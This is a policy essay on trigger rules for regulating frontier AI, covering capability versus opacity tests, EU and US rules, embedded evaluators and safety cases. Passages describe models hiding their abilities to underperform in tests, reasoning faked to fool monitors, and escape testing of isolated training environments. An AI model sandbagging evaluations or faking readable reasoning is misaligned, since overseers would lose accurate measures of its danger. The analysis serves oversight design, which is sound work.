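The rules differ only on the spam filter and the break-in program. The "or" rule burdens the filter without preventing any large-scale harm. The "and" rule and the rising-proof rule exempt the break-in program because an engineer can explain every line of it. Hubinger was worried about models that deceive their developers, so this exemption is a fault only if legislators rely on his rule to prevent misuse as well.

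The presumption rule sorts all four sensibly, but only with good evidence of capability. If the law presumed capability from training compute alone, the break-in program would be exempt, since nobody trained it. The result also depends on what the developer must prove. If it has to show that its system lacks the dangerous ability, the rule is a capability test that puts the burden of proof on the developer. If it only has to show that it understands the system, the rule becomes an "and" rule, and the break-in program is exempt again.

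### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a regulator has to sort 1,000 systems, of which 20 are dangerous. (All the numbers here are invented.) A capability test flags 90% of the dangerous systems and 2% of the harmless ones. An opacity test flags 95% of the dangerous systems and 90% of the harmless ones, because most modern systems are hard to explain whether or not they are dangerous.

If the two tests err independently, the "and" rule flags a dangerous system with probability $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$. The "or" rule misses one only when both tests do, with probability $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$. The table gives the average results for the 20 dangerous and 980 harmless systems. Its last column does not assume independence.

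| Rule | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems flagged | Dangerous systems missed if opacity hides ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test alone | 2.0 | 19.6 | 7.7 |
| Opacity test alone | 1.0 | 882 | 1.0 |
| "And" rule | 2.9 | 17.6 | 8.6 |
| "Or" rule | 0.1 | 884 | 0.1 |

Compared with the capability test alone, the "and" rule flags two fewer harmless systems but misses almost one more dangerous one. That is a bad trade if the danger is catastrophic. The "or" rule catches nearly every dangerous system, but it flags about 44 harmless systems for every dangerous one.

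Independence is a doubtful assumption because a model that nobody can read may be able to underperform in tests without anyone noticing. The last column therefore assumes that the capability test still catches 90% of dangerous systems that people can understand but only 60% of those that the opacity test flags. The capability test then misses 7.7 of the 20 dangerous systems, and the "and" rule misses even more. The "or" rule is unaffected because the opacity test catches the additional systems that the capability test misses.

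The two tests are probably not independent among the harmless systems either. Those that do well on a capability test are mostly large neural networks, which are also opaque. If the opacity test flags all 19.6 of the harmless systems that the capability test flags, the "and" rule flags as many harmless systems as the capability test alone.

A regulator could keep most of the "or" rule's protection and flag far fewer harmless systems by applying the rule only to systems that score high on a cheap test of general ability. Suppose this first test exempts 900 of the harmless systems and none of the dangerous ones. If the opacity test still flags 90% of the 80 harmless systems that remain, and the capability and opacity tests err independently among them, the "or" rule flags about 74 harmless systems instead of 884. It still misses only 0.1 of the dangerous systems. This resembles the rising-proof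 rule, except that a highly capable system faces the strict duties however well people understand it. The main weakness is that a model that can hide its ability from the first test never reaches the other two.

### Incentives and costs

Developers would respond to any of these rules, but the "and" rule is the easiest to game. A developer can escape it by passing either test, so it can work on whichever is easier to pass. Suppose the developers of five of the 20 dangerous systems train them to write reassuring reasoning that always fools the opacity test. If the two tests' errors are otherwise independent, the "and" rule then misses 7.2 dangerous systems instead of 2.9, and the "or" rule misses 0.6 instead of 0.1. Faking readable reasoning gains a developer much less under the "or" rule, because a system that the capability test flags stays under the strict duties anyway.

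Hiding a model's ability can benefit its developer under every rule that relies on capability tests, but least under a presumption, because a developer that tests its model badly has no convincing evidence to rebut it. The way refusals are scored also matters. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes in GPT-6 Astra's capability tests, assuming the model could have done what it declined to do. This may overstate the model's ability, but if a regulator counted refusals as failures, a developer could lower its model's score by training it to refuse.

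The "or" rule also discourages opaque designs, even in weak systems. A clinic might replace an accurate neural network with a less accurate model that people can read, purely to avoid the duties. A rising-proof rule discourages opaque designs only in powerful systems. A company that wanted to build a frontier model that reasons without text would have to weigh the gain in performance against the extra proof required. This seems fair, since the company chooses the design that makes the model harder to check, though some companies might move to a country without the rule.

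A broad trigger would hurt small developers most. If a full safety review costs \$200,000, reviewing everything that the capability test flags in the example costs about \$7.5 million, compared with about \$181 million for the "or" rule. One review costs 0.04% of yearly revenue for a company that earns \$500 million, but 20% for a start-up that earns \$1 million. For this reason, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft template for developers whose models are behind the leaders, starts with cheap preliminary evaluations. The template sets thresholds for hazardous abilities later, among its measures for frontier models.

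### Rebutting the presumption in the EU

The AI Act already presumes that models trained with large amounts of compute pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can argue when notifying the Commission of such a model that, "exceptionally", it poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject arguments that the provider hasn't sufficiently substantiated.

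"Specific characteristics" could in principle include a design that people understand unusually well, but the European Commission's guidelines leave little room for this. Although the guidelines are not legally binding, the Commission says they set out how it interprets and applies the Act. It directs providers to use actual or forecast benchmark results to show that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, and advises them to add details such as the model's architecture, training methods and expected use of tools. It does not consider safeguards suitable grounds for an exemption, because it believes the risk remains and the provider still has to manage it. Evidence about a model's internals might therefore help a provider only if it showed that the model lacked an ability.

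Suppose a company spends $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations on an inefficient training method, and the resulting model performs far below the leading ones. The company can send the Commission its benchmark results, but the strict duties apply while the Commission reviews them, so a company can't gain time by filing weak arguments. If the Commission accepts the case and the company later makes the model much more capable, it has to notify the Commission again.

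If the Commission puts a model into the class on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A provider therefore knows the number that triggers the presumption, how to contest it and, broadly, what evidence will count. It still does not know how far behind the leading models its model has to be for the challenge to succeed.

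### A threshold that stays classified

The United States has a capability trigger with much less legal certainty. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

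The best public hint about the threshold came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who said the framework should apply only to models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to every new version (Federal News Network, *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, 2026). A developer can't turn that description into a number. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had finished the framework but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system and listed which models it covers as one of the unknowns.

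There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that publishing the benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. But participating companies will presumably learn their own scores, while smaller developers and outside researchers can't find out the threshold or whether the NSA applies it consistently.

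De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a compromise modelled on export controls. For decades, these have used published limits, such as the bit length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Developers could use a public compute or capability threshold to predict when they would face a review, and classified tests could decide the outcome. She also wants the government to give its reasons in writing, let developers appeal, and allow release by default if the review deadline passes. Customers also have a lot at stake, since by her account an export-control order had shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days that summer.

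The order's trigger depends only on capability, yet a developer can't predict whether it will apply. A compute threshold is predictable because it is public, not because it measures danger better. A monitorability threshold could be just as predictable if a regulator published the tests and the pass mark, although published tests are easier to game.

### Coverage by size, then outside checks

Most laws on frontier models combine the two kinds of test in sequence. They first use compute or company size to decide which developers are covered, then require capability assessments and outside checks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that four measures recur in American state bills and international rules, including a written safety framework, its publication (often with redactions) and a risk assessment. These measures all apply once a developer is covered.

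*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that California's SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify that they keep them. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, is more optimistic. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. But it says that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the important early decisions. After finishing their work on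 the report, one of its writers joined Anthropic and one of its advisers joined OpenAI.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to a November summary of a post by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Federal bills that would require audits or testing before release had not become law by November. A compliance audit can establish that a company ran the tests it promised and followed its own procedures, but a company that promised weak tests can pass without anyone learning much about its model.

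In the EU, a public authority can investigate AI models itself. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. Mondaq adds that the Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU in serious cases, and that fines for ignoring a request or obstructing an evaluation can reach €15 million or 3% of global turnover. So far the Office seems to have mainly used its power to ask questions. Mätzler's December article, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their stricter duties. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

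These powers allow the EU to check a provider's evidence without making understanding part of the trigger. But Martino Lena argues that access alone isn't enough, because providers still largely decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. She would have the AI Office publish a list of the points where providers make these judgements and require every provider to explain its choice at each one. This would let the Office see which companies consistently make unusual choices, though it wouldn't set a standard.

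### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer and follows a model's development, instead of testing only the finished product from outside. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to the idea in September 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and talk to staff. Such access could have mattered before the Hugging Face breach, when staff saw warning signs in research runs that no test of a released product would have covered.

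Embedded evaluation would also provide a high grade of auditability, but the evaluators' independence is less certain. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

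Trade secrets have caused the sharpest disagreement. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both had endorsed editorial independence in September. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened. It told Reuters that it lets evaluators it has already worked with control their conclusions and what they publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

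Some secrecy is legitimate, because an evaluator who later works for a rival could take valuable methods there. But a trade secret can also be evidence of danger, such as the details of a training method that rewards cheating. A regulator could resolve part of this conflict by receiving the full report in confidence and letting the company redact only the public version. The regulator could then use the secret to decide whether strict duties apply, without revealing it to competitors.

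Staff also need to know what they may tell an evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, a legal duty to give evaluators access would have to define which communications are protected, or employees may decide it is safer to say nothing.

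The White House accord of 29 September extends the idea to more companies. Six, including Google and Meta, pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) cites researchers who doubt that today's evaluations can predict a model's behaviour outside the settings tested, so better access alone won't settle whether a model is dangerous. Martino Lena's article mentions Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Public inspectors would depend less on the companies for money but would face the same scientific limits.

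### Safety cases before training

Safety cases are structured arguments that come from older safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Once a model is too capable for its developer to argue that it is unable to cause harm, the case needs other evidence, some of which depends on understanding the model. Requiring a safety case therefore works like a rising-proof rule, but the developer can also be required to explain how it will prevent misuse.

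On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for something close to this during development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Applying the requirement during training is an advantage over rules that apply at release, since the Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

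By 18 November OpenAI had stronger precautions than in July. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before outside release. During training, when the model's tendencies are least certain, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and it now believes that frontier training should take place without live internet access. It tests the isolated environments by having its strongest models try to escape from them. However, OpenAI still writes the safety cases itself and decides whether they are good enough.

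OpenAI has since proposed a version for the whole industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each new capability threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further, and the first check would be how well people can monitor the model. One measure of progress would be *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

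$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that always gives the right token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but like a general benchmark score, it doesn't identify specific dangerous abilities. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests.

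This proposal comes closer to a rising-proof rule than any other from a developer, and shared thresholds would reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping. But it doesn't specify the capability threshold or the monitorability score needed to pass. Astra's release shows why the passing score matters. Martino Lena recounts that OpenAI released the model although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, treated its alignment as the main safeguard, and said that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. If a regulator had set a minimum score beforehand, it could have required OpenAI to restore monitorability first, or to prove in some other way that the model's alignment deserved that much trust.
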